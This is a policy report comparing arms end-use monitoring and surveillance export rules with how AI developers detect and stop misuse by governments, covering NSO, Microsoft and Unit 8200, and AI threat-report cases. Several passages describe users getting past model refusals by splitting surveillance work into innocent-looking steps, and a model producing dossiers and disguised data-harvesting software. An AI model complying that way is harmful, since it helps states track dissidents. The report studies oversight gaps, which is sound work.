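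Officials compare the names on the application with a watch list of about 295,000 entities and decide whether to order a check. They consider 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar buyer, according to *End-Use Monitoring in the Northern Triangle*, a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The State Department doesn't have to do a minimum number of checks.

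Before the department grants a licence, officials can check whether the buyer exists and placed the order. They can check again before the goods leave the United States, and after delivery they can check whether the goods arrived and who has them. If they find a problem, the department can refuse the licence, remove a company from it, or add a name to the watch list. It can also refer the case to its compliance office, which handles civil enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

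In the 2025 fiscal year, the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 percent of them unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The table shows the leading reasons. Their counts add up to more than the number of unfavourable cases, so some cases probably had several reasons.

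| Reason for an unfavourable result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 55 |
| Officials found damaging information or an unreliable party | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the delivery | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 9 |
| The storage was not secure | 5 |

The same firm reported in *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* that more than a third of the cases closed a year earlier were unfavourable. The change is weak evidence about arms buyers in general, because officials pick the cases that look risky.

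Blue Lantern is supposed to give reasonable assurance that buyers use weapons for their stated purpose. But most of the reasons in the table concern who the buyer is and where the goods are. "Damaging information" could include abuse, but a real police force that ordered its rifles, received them and stored them securely would probably pass however it used them.

### How Golden Sentry works

Golden Sentry has more steps, which the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency sets out in its manual, *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)*.

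1. Before the transfer, the receiving government promises to use the equipment only for its intended purpose, keep it secure, and ask permission before passing it on. It also agrees to let American officials observe how it uses the equipment.
2. For most of the sensitive items, American inspectors certify the storage site before anything arrives.
3. After delivery, military staff at the US embassy carry out "routine" monitoring, which means looking at some of the equipment at least once a quarter.
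4. Sensitive items get "enhanced" monitoring. Staff count them every year by serial number and inspect the security of the site.
5. Teams from the agency visit some countries to assess compliance. They normally say which items they want to see about 90 days in advance. The agency can also order a special inspection if it suspects a violation.

The State Department investigates suspected violations and has to report substantial ones to Congress. If the president or Congress finds that a country has substantially violated its agreement, the country can't receive more American arms until the president decides that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it won't happen again.

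### Why the checks rarely find misuse

Some routine checks are very light. GAO's auditors found that embassy staff had completed one by looking at a social media post of an American-supplied plane carrying COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly past during an Independence Day celebration.

Pentagon officials told GAO that Golden Sentry isn't designed to verify how recipients use equipment, although the programme's guidance listed preventing misuse as a goal. The visits check whether recipients still have the equipment and protect it properly. Officials said they were more likely to learn about misuse from the press or another outside source, but they didn't always follow up such reports. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department, for example, investigated a 2018 newspaper report that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made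 rifles.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance of proper use. The Pentagon agreed, but as of December 2025 it was still working on a study with the State Department, according to the list of recommendations in GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022).

The programme mainly protects American technology. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (May 2026) set clearer criteria for enhanced monitoring. They cover equipment that contains military secrets or built-in encryption, and small weapons that terrorists could steal and hide. They don't include the risk that the recipient will use a weapon against its own people.

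During a war, it is hard even to count the weapons supplied. By November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the items in Israel that required enhanced monitoring, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, as Noury (2025) reported in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*. In Ukraine, early reviews found gaps in the tracking of sensitive weapons, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks (The Intercept, 2025). With enough money and people, then, a supplier can keep track of who holds its weapons.

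It is much less clear that more staff would have revealed misuse. In *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*, three members of Congress quote the Pentagon's position that it is "not feasible" to monitor how recipients use weapons in operations. The Pentagon's reasons are that there are too many weapons and too few staff, and that officials can't get into areas of fighting or would be in danger there. These obstacles are serious, but they don't explain why officials ignored a newspaper article, which they could have read without going near the fighting.

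The State Department also handled known incidents poorly. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (GAO, 2025) examined a Pentagon list of 158 possible violations, which included lost equipment and unauthorised transfers as well as misuse. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For more than 150 other incidents, it couldn't show that it had decided whether the law required a report. One official didn't remember a case in which an American military vehicle had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation.

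GAO also examined 12 incidents in detail. While these were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. The department could document its findings for only two of the 12. In at least one other case, though, it paused security assistance to a country after confirming an unauthorised transfer.

### Rules for selling surveillance technology

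Governments have also tried to make sellers of surveillance technology consider misuse before they export. In September 2020 the State Department published guidance for American companies that sell surveillance products or services to foreign governments. It applies the UN's principles on business and human rights to these sales. It also explains how to carry out due diligence and lists red flags (Lester and O'Kane, *US guidance on providing surveillance equipment to foreign governments*, 2020). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) thought the guidance would be particularly helpful for products that don't need an export licence. Most sales of AI models don't need one.

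The U.S. Department of State's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019) covered products with "intended and unintended surveillance capabilities". That phrase fits language models, which developers don't build mainly to watch people. But the department said when it announced the final guidance (2020) that following it is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

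The European Union went further in a 2021 regulation on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Exporters need a licence for items on a control list. Since 2013, the EU has added five categories of surveillance tools to that list, such as phone interception systems. Article 5 adds a catch-all rule for "cyber-surveillance items" that aren't on the list. An exporter that learns that such an item is intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations must tell its national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence. The authority can also require a licence without a report from the exporter.

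In October 2024 the European Commission published guidelines on Article 5, a day after member states approved the text as the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). Two of the definitions matter most for AI developers:

- A cyber-surveillance item must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of its design, although it can have other uses.
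- An exporter is "aware" of a planned misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it. A mere possibility isn't enough, but the exporter must have taken steps to find out.

A standard frontier model would almost certainly fail the first test. An integrator's product might pass, because under the guidelines a whole system that combines cameras or other sources with AI can count as a cyber-surveillance item. A model its developer trained to match posts to phones might also pass, because the definition covers tools that analyse data as well as tools that collect it.

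The guidelines also list red flags that a developer could use for any security client. These include information that governments have already misused a similar product, and a buyer's obvious ties to a government that has a record of repression. The interior ministry in the example is part of such a government, if the press reports of earlier arrests are accurate.

Exporters and authorities have made little use of Article 5. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thinks one likely reason is that exporters don't know how to apply it. Companies asked for worked examples, but the Commission didn't include any in its guidelines. It is also unclear whether the rule covers face recognition that uses footage from visible street cameras, since people can see the cameras. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed points out in *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls*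 that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

### NSO's promises and its clients' conduct

NSO, the spyware company that WhatsApp sued, is a useful test of what a seller can achieve by vetting its customers. It says it follows the UN principles. According to a statement by NSO Group, customers must agree to use Pegasus "only for the prevention or investigation of crimes and terrorism" and to report any misuse. The company can suspend or end service to customers who break these terms.

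NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes a vetting process that runs from an initial risk rating through due diligence to approval and renewal. Sales also need approval from export authorities. An earlier *NSO Transparency Report* names Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus as the countries that regulate its exports. The table shows the results NSO has reported.

| Period | Reported result |
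|---|---|
| Up to the first report in 2021 | More than $300 million in sales rejected |
| May 2020 to April 2021 | About 15 percent of potential new Pegasus deals rejected over human rights |
| 2022 and 2023 | Six government customers suspended or terminated, at a cost of $57 million in revenue |
| 2024 | Three investigations, one customer terminated and another put under extra conditions; more than $20 million in new business rejected |

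The 15 percent figure appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Has NSO phone hacking co. finally gone transparent*, and the figures since 2022 come from *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*. If they are accurate, NSO gave up a good deal of money, which many companies with a human rights policy can't show they have done. But NSO didn't name the customers it dropped, so outsiders can't check the figures or find out whether a particular abuser lost access. It also gave no information about the third investigation in 2024.

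NSO's clients kept targeting journalists, such as those at El Faro. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that someone had used Pegasus against two Serbian journalists. The Record reports that this was the third time in two years Amnesty had documented such attacks on Serbian civil society, and that researchers have tied NSO's technology to the murder of Jamal Khashoggi. Serbia holds elections and is a candidate to join the EU, so a check that looked only at the country might well have missed the problem.

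NSO's main difficulty is that it can't see what its customers do. The company says it doesn't operate Pegasus and has no "real-time visibility" of the people its customers investigate. It therefore relies on vetting customers before the sale and on complaints afterwards. Most victims never complain, because the spyware is designed to stay hidden. In its 2023 report, NSO credited its compliance work for a significant fall in reports of misuse. Its compliance work may be the reason, but reports would also fall if customers became better at avoiding detection.

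Amnesty International (2021) asked NSO for evidence that outsiders could assess. It called on the company to publish its audit results and argued that NSO could also disclose its vetting steps. In *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*, Danna Ingleton of Amnesty Tech complained that NSO had ignored remedies for victims and compared its report to a sales brochure. AI developers that keep their exceptions for governments private invite the same criticism.

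### What carries over to AI models

Counting is the most effective part of arms monitoring, but it is almost useless for a model. An inspector who finds a missile in its sealed container knows that nobody has fired it. A count of a ministry's user accounts would not reveal how it uses the model, because its analysts could use the same account to summarise burglary reports and to rank protesters. An agency that has its own copy of a model can also make more copies, which have no serial numbers to check.

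A provider that hosts its model can see it in use more easily than an arms seller can see its weapons in use. Of the Pentagon's four reasons for not monitoring operations, danger and lack of access don't apply to a computer in the provider's own data centre, but volume and staffing do. A large ministry could send millions of prompts a month, far more than people could read, though software can pick out some for review. That software might not catch a ministry that hides its purpose, and the contract might not let anyone look at the prompts.

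| Practice | Weapons | Hosted model | Copy run by the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the buyer before the sale | Possible | Possible, if resellers pass on the buyer's name | Possible for a private sale, but anyone can download open weights |
| Get written promises about use | Possible, but breaches are hard to prove | Possible, and logs can prove a breach | Possible, but breaches are hard to prove |
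| Count the product | Possible | Of little use | Unreliable, since copying is easy |
| Watch how the buyer uses it | Rarely possible | Possible, if someone keeps and reviews prompts | Only if the agency allows it |
| Stop further use | Slow, mainly by refusing parts and future sales | Immediate | Usually impossible |

The ability to cut off a customer also helps only if the provider learns of the abuse. NSO could suspend customers, but it mostly had to wait for somebody else to discover what they had done. An AI provider that never reviews the ministry's prompts would be in the same position, even though the evidence is on its own computers.

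Several practices from the arms programmes would be worth copying. Under Blue Lantern, a foreign party that refuses to cooperate can fail a check for that reason alone. A developer could apply the same rule to a security agency that won't say what it wants a model for. Golden Sentry inspectors approve a storage site before sensitive weapons arrive, and a developer could insist that its cloud provider have a working system for reviewing prompts before the police get access. A shared watch list would also help. The government checks all arms licence applicants against the same list, whereas an agency that one AI developer has dropped can apply to another that doesn't know it was dropped.

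The audits also show what to do after a warning. A developer should record every credible report, assign someone to investigate it, set a deadline and write down the result. It should also refuse to expand or renew a contract while a serious complaint is open, which would avoid the situation behind the $46 billion in arms sales. The investigator shouldn't work for the sales team. According to GAO, embassy staff who manage arms transfers sometimes hesitated to report badly secured night-vision devices because doing so might damage relations with the host country. An account manager with a large government client would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

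Governments might refuse to let a foreign company review their prompts, which would often be reasonable for intelligence work. But many governments already let American officials inspect their armouries in exchange for weapons, which suggests they will accept some inspection from a supplier they need. A private developer has much less bargaining power than the United States, and prompts reveal more than the contents of an armoury do. Governments would probably accept review by the cloud provider or an independent expert with a security clearance more easily than review by the developer's own staff.

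### Export rules and remote access

When an agency uses a hosted model, the model may never leave the developer's country, and only the prompts and answers cross the border. Export rules developed around goods, software and technical plans, and fit this arrangement badly. Since 2009, for example, the US Commerce Department has treated renting out computing power as a service that its export rules don't cover. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but dropped it in May.

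On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A Chinese developer would therefore need a licence to install a restricted model in a foreign interior ministry's data centre, but not to let the ministry use the same model over the internet.

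The draft's exemption makes some sense, because the developer of a hosted model can still log its use and switch it off. But the exemption doesn't depend on the developer doing either. The commerce ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse, and it makes no difference to the people on the list where the model runs.

The United States has taken a different approach with AI chips. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Previously, Chinese AI developers could use Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. The new rule controls remote access by licensing the hardware, which has to cross a border or at least change hands. To comply,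 a data centre operator presumably has to know who its large remote customers are.

A rule against misuse could borrow this method by requiring cloud companies to identify the police and security agencies that use their most capable models. But the chip rule wouldn't protect the detainees, because it depends on the customer's nationality and not on how the customer uses the computing power. It may deny access to a Chinese company designing medicines, yet it doesn't limit how much an abusive ministry elsewhere can rent.

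## Whether developers can detect and stop misuse by governments

Because Anthropic and OpenAI host their models, they have been able to catch and ban people working for security services in China, Iran and elsewhere. But the people in their reports used ordinary accounts, and neither company describes any of them as a government client. The best-documented case of misuse by a government client involves Microsoft, which learned from a newspaper what an Israeli intelligence unit was allegedly storing on its servers.

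### How a developer enforces its policy

Enforcement starts with the refusals that the model learns in training, which work best when a request is openly harmful. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. It refused less consistently when the user split the work into small jobs that looked like ordinary web development.

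The developer also runs classifiers, which estimate how likely a prompt or answer is to break a rule. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the software blocks the exchange or flags it for a person to read. Because serious misuse is rare, most flags may be wrong. Suppose the interior ministry in the hypothetical case sends a million prompts a month, and 100 of them help to rank protesters. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce about 10,000 flags, only 90 of them correct. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 340 hours a month, or the time of two full-time employees. The developer could afford that, but two minutes with a single prompt may not be enough to tell what it is for.

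Investigators can review everything an account has done, compare its sessions, sign-up details and internet addresses, and search for the results online. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions, for example, used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to disguise their location, but repeatedly named their employers in conversations with Claude. Investigators also depend on outsiders. Anthropic traced two of the nine influence operations in its report from tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the other from OpenAI.

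If the investigators find a violation, the developer usually bans the account. This stops the work in progress, but the user can often open another account. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. So developers also turn what they learn into new detection rules and share details with other companies.

### What changes when the customer is a state

A security agency that pays for access can weaken all of these methods, often for legitimate reasons. The developer may have loosened the model's refusals for police work, and the remaining refusals can't separate legal requests from illegal ones, because the two can be worded identically. "Find the phones that were near this address on both nights" could help catch an arsonist or identify people who attended two opposition meetings. Whether the request is legal depends on the warrant, the suspected offence and the officer's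 purpose, none of which the prompt has to mention.

On a classified network, a classifier is useful to the developer only if the developer receives its alerts. Anthropic did not receive them at the Pentagon. Even if a developer runs its own classifiers, as OpenAI says it does there, only staff with security clearances could read a flagged prompt, and they could tell the public very little about it.

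Some customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once the model replies. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have nothing to read afterwards. This matters most when analysts split a forbidden job into innocent-looking steps, as they did at the ministry, because the purpose becomes clear only when someone reads the steps together.

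Integrators also make misuse harder to detect and stop. A developer may see one large account that serves a dozen agencies, and may be unable to tell whether a batch of names came from a tax office or the secret police. Anthropic, for example, had to ask Palantir whether a military raid had involved Anthropic's technology. If a developer does discover abuse, it has to persuade the integrator to act or cut off everyone who uses that account.

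Suspending access does not stop an agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. In its June memorandum, the White House aims to prevent developers from suspending access even to hosted models that American national security agencies depend on.

### Privacy as a reason not to look

Some limits on monitoring protect the public. A health ministry's prompts may contain diagnoses, and a family court's may contain the names of abused children. The patients and children never agreed to let a foreign company's employees read their files, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If a ministry uses a model to track protesters, anyone who reviews its prompts will also see the protesters' movements. A developer that searches every customer's conversations for signs of political activity has built its own surveillance system, and a government could order it to hand over what it finds.

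But companies currently protect privacy unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their threat reports by studying what individual users had typed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes workers at a Cambodian scam centre who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Microsoft never opened the Israeli unit's files, even after finding evidence that supported parts of the allegations against the unit. The comparison isn't exact, because Microsoft was also renting out storage, and business customers usually get stronger promises of confidentiality than individuals do. Still, it is hard to defend giving an army more privacy than an individual chatbot user when the army can do much more harm.

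A provider can learn a good deal without reading any content, because its business records show how much a customer uses, when, and which services it buys. It could open the content only when those records or an outside complaint suggest serious abuse, leave the reading to an independent lawyer with a security clearance, and log every access. If the contract explained this, an honest agency could decide whether to accept it before signing.

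### Covert users in the threat reports

Anthropic's September report covers accounts it banned between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides the nine influence operations, it describes ten surveillance cases. The table sorts these, along with the main Chinese cases from OpenAI's reports, by who used the account.

| Case | Who was behind it, according to the developer | Type of user |
|---|---|---|
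| Anthropic: phone surveillance in Mali | A consultant working with state intelligence | Covert state user |
| Anthropic: suppression of dissent in China | People linked to city police and state security | Covert state users |
| Anthropic: dossiers on religious leaders in Asia | A Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation | Covert state user |
| Anthropic: briefings on Chinese dissidents, and recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Probably contractors for the Chinese state | Covert state users |
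| Anthropic: surveillance software in Iran | Two units tied to paramilitary and security agencies | Covert state users |
| Anthropic: three other Iranian cases | Iran-linked users whose employers it does not name | Unclear |
| Anthropic: profiling of people in Iran and the Gulf | Apparently S2T, a commercial surveillance company | Private company, customers unknown |
| Anthropic: four propaganda operations for Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates | State media workers, state institutions and a person linked to officials | Covert state users |
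| Anthropic: five other influence operations | Private firms, a marketer and supporters of opposition movements | No proven state user |
| OpenAI, 2025: plans for monitoring Uyghurs and social media | People apparently linked to Chinese government bodies | Covert state users |
| OpenAI, February 2026: harassment of China's critics | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Covert state user |
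| OpenAI, June 2026: two propaganda campaigns | Probably a contractor for provincial governments, and a group with unclear ties to the state | One probable covert state user, one unclear |

The Mali case shows how much a state can gain from one ordinary subscription. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and phone calls, and can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had that requirement removed from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number.

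Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work on Claude but not the surveillance, because the intelligence service runs the finished system on its own computers with other models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, describes other users who switched to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

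Refusals did not reliably prevent misuse. Claude refused to help a Chinese user write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could include coercive questioning and close monitoring. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

The two Iranian units had similar success. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but wrote much of their surveillance software, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The unit also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

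Anthropic acted earlier in the case it links to S2T, banning the user's account in June 2026 while the system was still a pilot. The user had given Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the system's later stages against real targets.

OpenAI's cases mostly involve planning and paperwork. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The user didn't ask ChatGPT to build the system, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. The company called its evidence a limited snapshot of individual users rather than proof that Chinese agencies had adopted its models on a large scale.

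A refusal also did little to stop a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. That month, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, though few people had seen them. It learned about a larger operation mainly through the user's requests to edit other reports, which described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines.

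In one case in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a well-known dissident. In the other, it gave general advice on storing data for a system that would monitor "key persons" online, but did not explain how to collect the data. OpenAI banned more propaganda accounts later in the year. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a group from Russia. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), OpenAI reported a Russian front organisation in Latin America and a set of fake Iranian journalists in October.

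These reports show that developers can catch some covert state users, but not what share they catch. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, and neither company says how many accounts it investigated or estimates how many it missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that offenders also combine models from several companies. Each developer may therefore see only part of an operation.

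Most of the state users in the reports worked for China, Iran or Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Ministries there could not have been clients, so Anthropic lost no government contracts by banning their staff. The absence of government clients from the reports could mean that clients behave better, that developers can't see what clients do, or that developers deal with clients' violations privately. The published evidence fits all three explanations.

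### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main agency for intercepting communications, used Microsoft's Azure cloud under the defence ministry's contracts. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Davies and Abraham (2025) described the meeting and its aftermath in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, published on August 6 as part of a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call.

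The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. They found that, from 2022, the unit used Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. People involved described the scale as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, the archive held more than 200 million hours of audio, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’*. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped to prepare airstrikes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

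Microsoft had already investigated its work for the ministry once, after employees raised concerns. In May 2025, it announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of staff, reviewed documents, and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the government cloud that other providers ran for the ministry. Those limits don't explain why Microsoft missed the archive, which was allegedly on its own servers.

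A better explanation may be that the employees who knew did not tell the company. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, reports that some Microsoft staff in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and appeared to understand the system's military purpose. Executives later had to consider whether these employees had concealed information from the first review. The Guardian also alleged that Microsoft had provided Israeli military intelligence with about 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, during the war, so the company may have had many employees it could have asked.

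On August 15, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's content. In a message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, company president Smith (2025) explained that Microsoft does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The obstacle he described was a promise to customers, though there may also have been technical barriers. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of this promise.

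The business records still supported parts of the reporting. They showed that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms.

By then, Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, it did so within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. The seven-week wait apparently gave the unit time to move the recordings, so cutting off its access did little for the people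 recorded. Still, suspending the account on the day of the article would have been a drastic response to allegations Microsoft had not checked.

The suspension was also limited. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes. By June 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, had left, and the company had put the Israeli business under its French management. Several managers in the Israeli government division had reportedly left too, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. ArcaMax reported that neither Microsoft nor Haimovich attributed his departure to the inquiry.

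Microsoft closed the inquiry on June 4, 2026, without changing its findings. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it promised five improvements:

- a stronger human rights review before national security contracts
- closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances
- regular reviews of its policies as circumstances change
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
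- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously

The change on clearances may matter most, because the law may bar an employee with a foreign clearance from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objects that nobody examined the data itself, so the inquiry could not establish what the unit had recorded or how it used the calls.

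Business records would be less useful for detecting misuse of a language model than misuse of cloud storage. Millions of hours of audio take up a lot of storage, which appears in the provider's billing records, but ranking a thousand protesters might use no more computing power than summarising a few long reports. The provider could still notice a sharp rise in a ministry's use during a month of demonstrations and ask why.

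### Seven tests

The table's assessments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are based mainly on how they treat government clients. The table indicates where these companies have published evidence only about covert users.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | Yes, though a contract can change it | Partly: some limits depend on what the law authorises | Partly: it bans "mass surveillance of civilians", which leaves room for dispute |
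| Disclosed exceptions | Partly: criteria and an example, but no list of agencies | Partly: extracts from its Pentagon contract | Partly: it admits giving Israel emergency help in 2023, with few details |
| Screening before sale | No verdict: published criteria, no results | No verdict: a new approval rule, no results | Inadequate for Unit 8200; the improved review is unproven |
| Monitoring | Good on covert users; poor at the Pentagon | Good on covert users; its claims about the Pentagon are unverified | Failed with Unit 8200 |
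| Investigation | Good on covert users; no verdict on clients | Good on covert users; no verdict on clients | Partly: the second review confirmed what the first had missed |
| Sanction | Bans covert users; no verdict on clients | Bans covert users; no verdict on clients | Yes, but probably too late to stop the surveillance |
| Remedy | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Having a clear rule is the easiest test for a company to pass, and passing it shows the least about how the company behaves. Smith says Microsoft has opposed the mass surveillance of civilians for more than two decades, yet the archive apparently ran on its servers for three years. Detailed rules do more good when someone checks a customer's plans against them before the sale.

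Outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic or OpenAI screens and monitors government customers, because neither has published its decisions. They could report how many police and intelligence agencies applied, how many they refused and for what kinds of reason, without naming anyone. Even NSO Group, which sells spyware to governments, has published figures like these. OpenAI could also report how many prompts its classifiers flagged on government systems and how many led to an inquiry. Secrecy law might prevent the companies from publishing figures about the Pentagon, so the lack of those figures is not evidence of failure, but it is a weaker reason for withholding figures about a city police department.

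Microsoft looks worse than the other two in parts of the table, partly because its failure became public. But it also cut off part of a paying military's service over surveillance, which neither of the others has shown it would do to a client. Microsoft deserves credit for that, even though journalists prompted the decision.

The evidence on other developers supports narrower conclusions. Google has a clear rule on tracking, but with broad exceptions. In January 2025 its security researchers reported that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, so it does monitor covert users. Meta can't monitor or withdraw copies of its open Llama models that an agency runs itself. xAI's January 2025 policy was too general to count as a clear rule. Its spokesman did not answer when The Washington Times (2025) asked about misuse by foreign adversaries, but that doesn't prove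 xAI doesn't investigate. This evidence doesn't show how the three companies screen government clients or what they would do after finding abuse.

All three companies in the table do worst on remedy. In its final summary, Microsoft offers nothing to the Palestinians whose calls the unit allegedly recorded. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, but it does not report warning the people profiled in any of its ten surveillance cases. Apple and WhatsApp have warned people targeted with spyware, so warnings are practical when a company can identify the targets. A warning could endanger someone if the police read it first. In one case, a Chinese security bureau had asked Claude to find the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The risk from a warning is much smaller for the organisers of that march than for a petitioner inside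 China.

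## What happens when a supplier refuses a government

When Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services, the unit had apparently already moved its recordings. Many people expect refusals to end this way. If a government can buy the same thing elsewhere, a developer that refuses loses a contract and protects nobody. The fullest test of that expectation so far is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose.

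### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's limits for some time before it treated them as a threat. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those bans in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

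That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

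Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. This is probably the best fact on the Pentagon's side, because commanders would not want to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation, though Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility.

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic then raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the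 use. The Pentagon's records don't show whether the executive who contacted Palantir was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the raid or something else.

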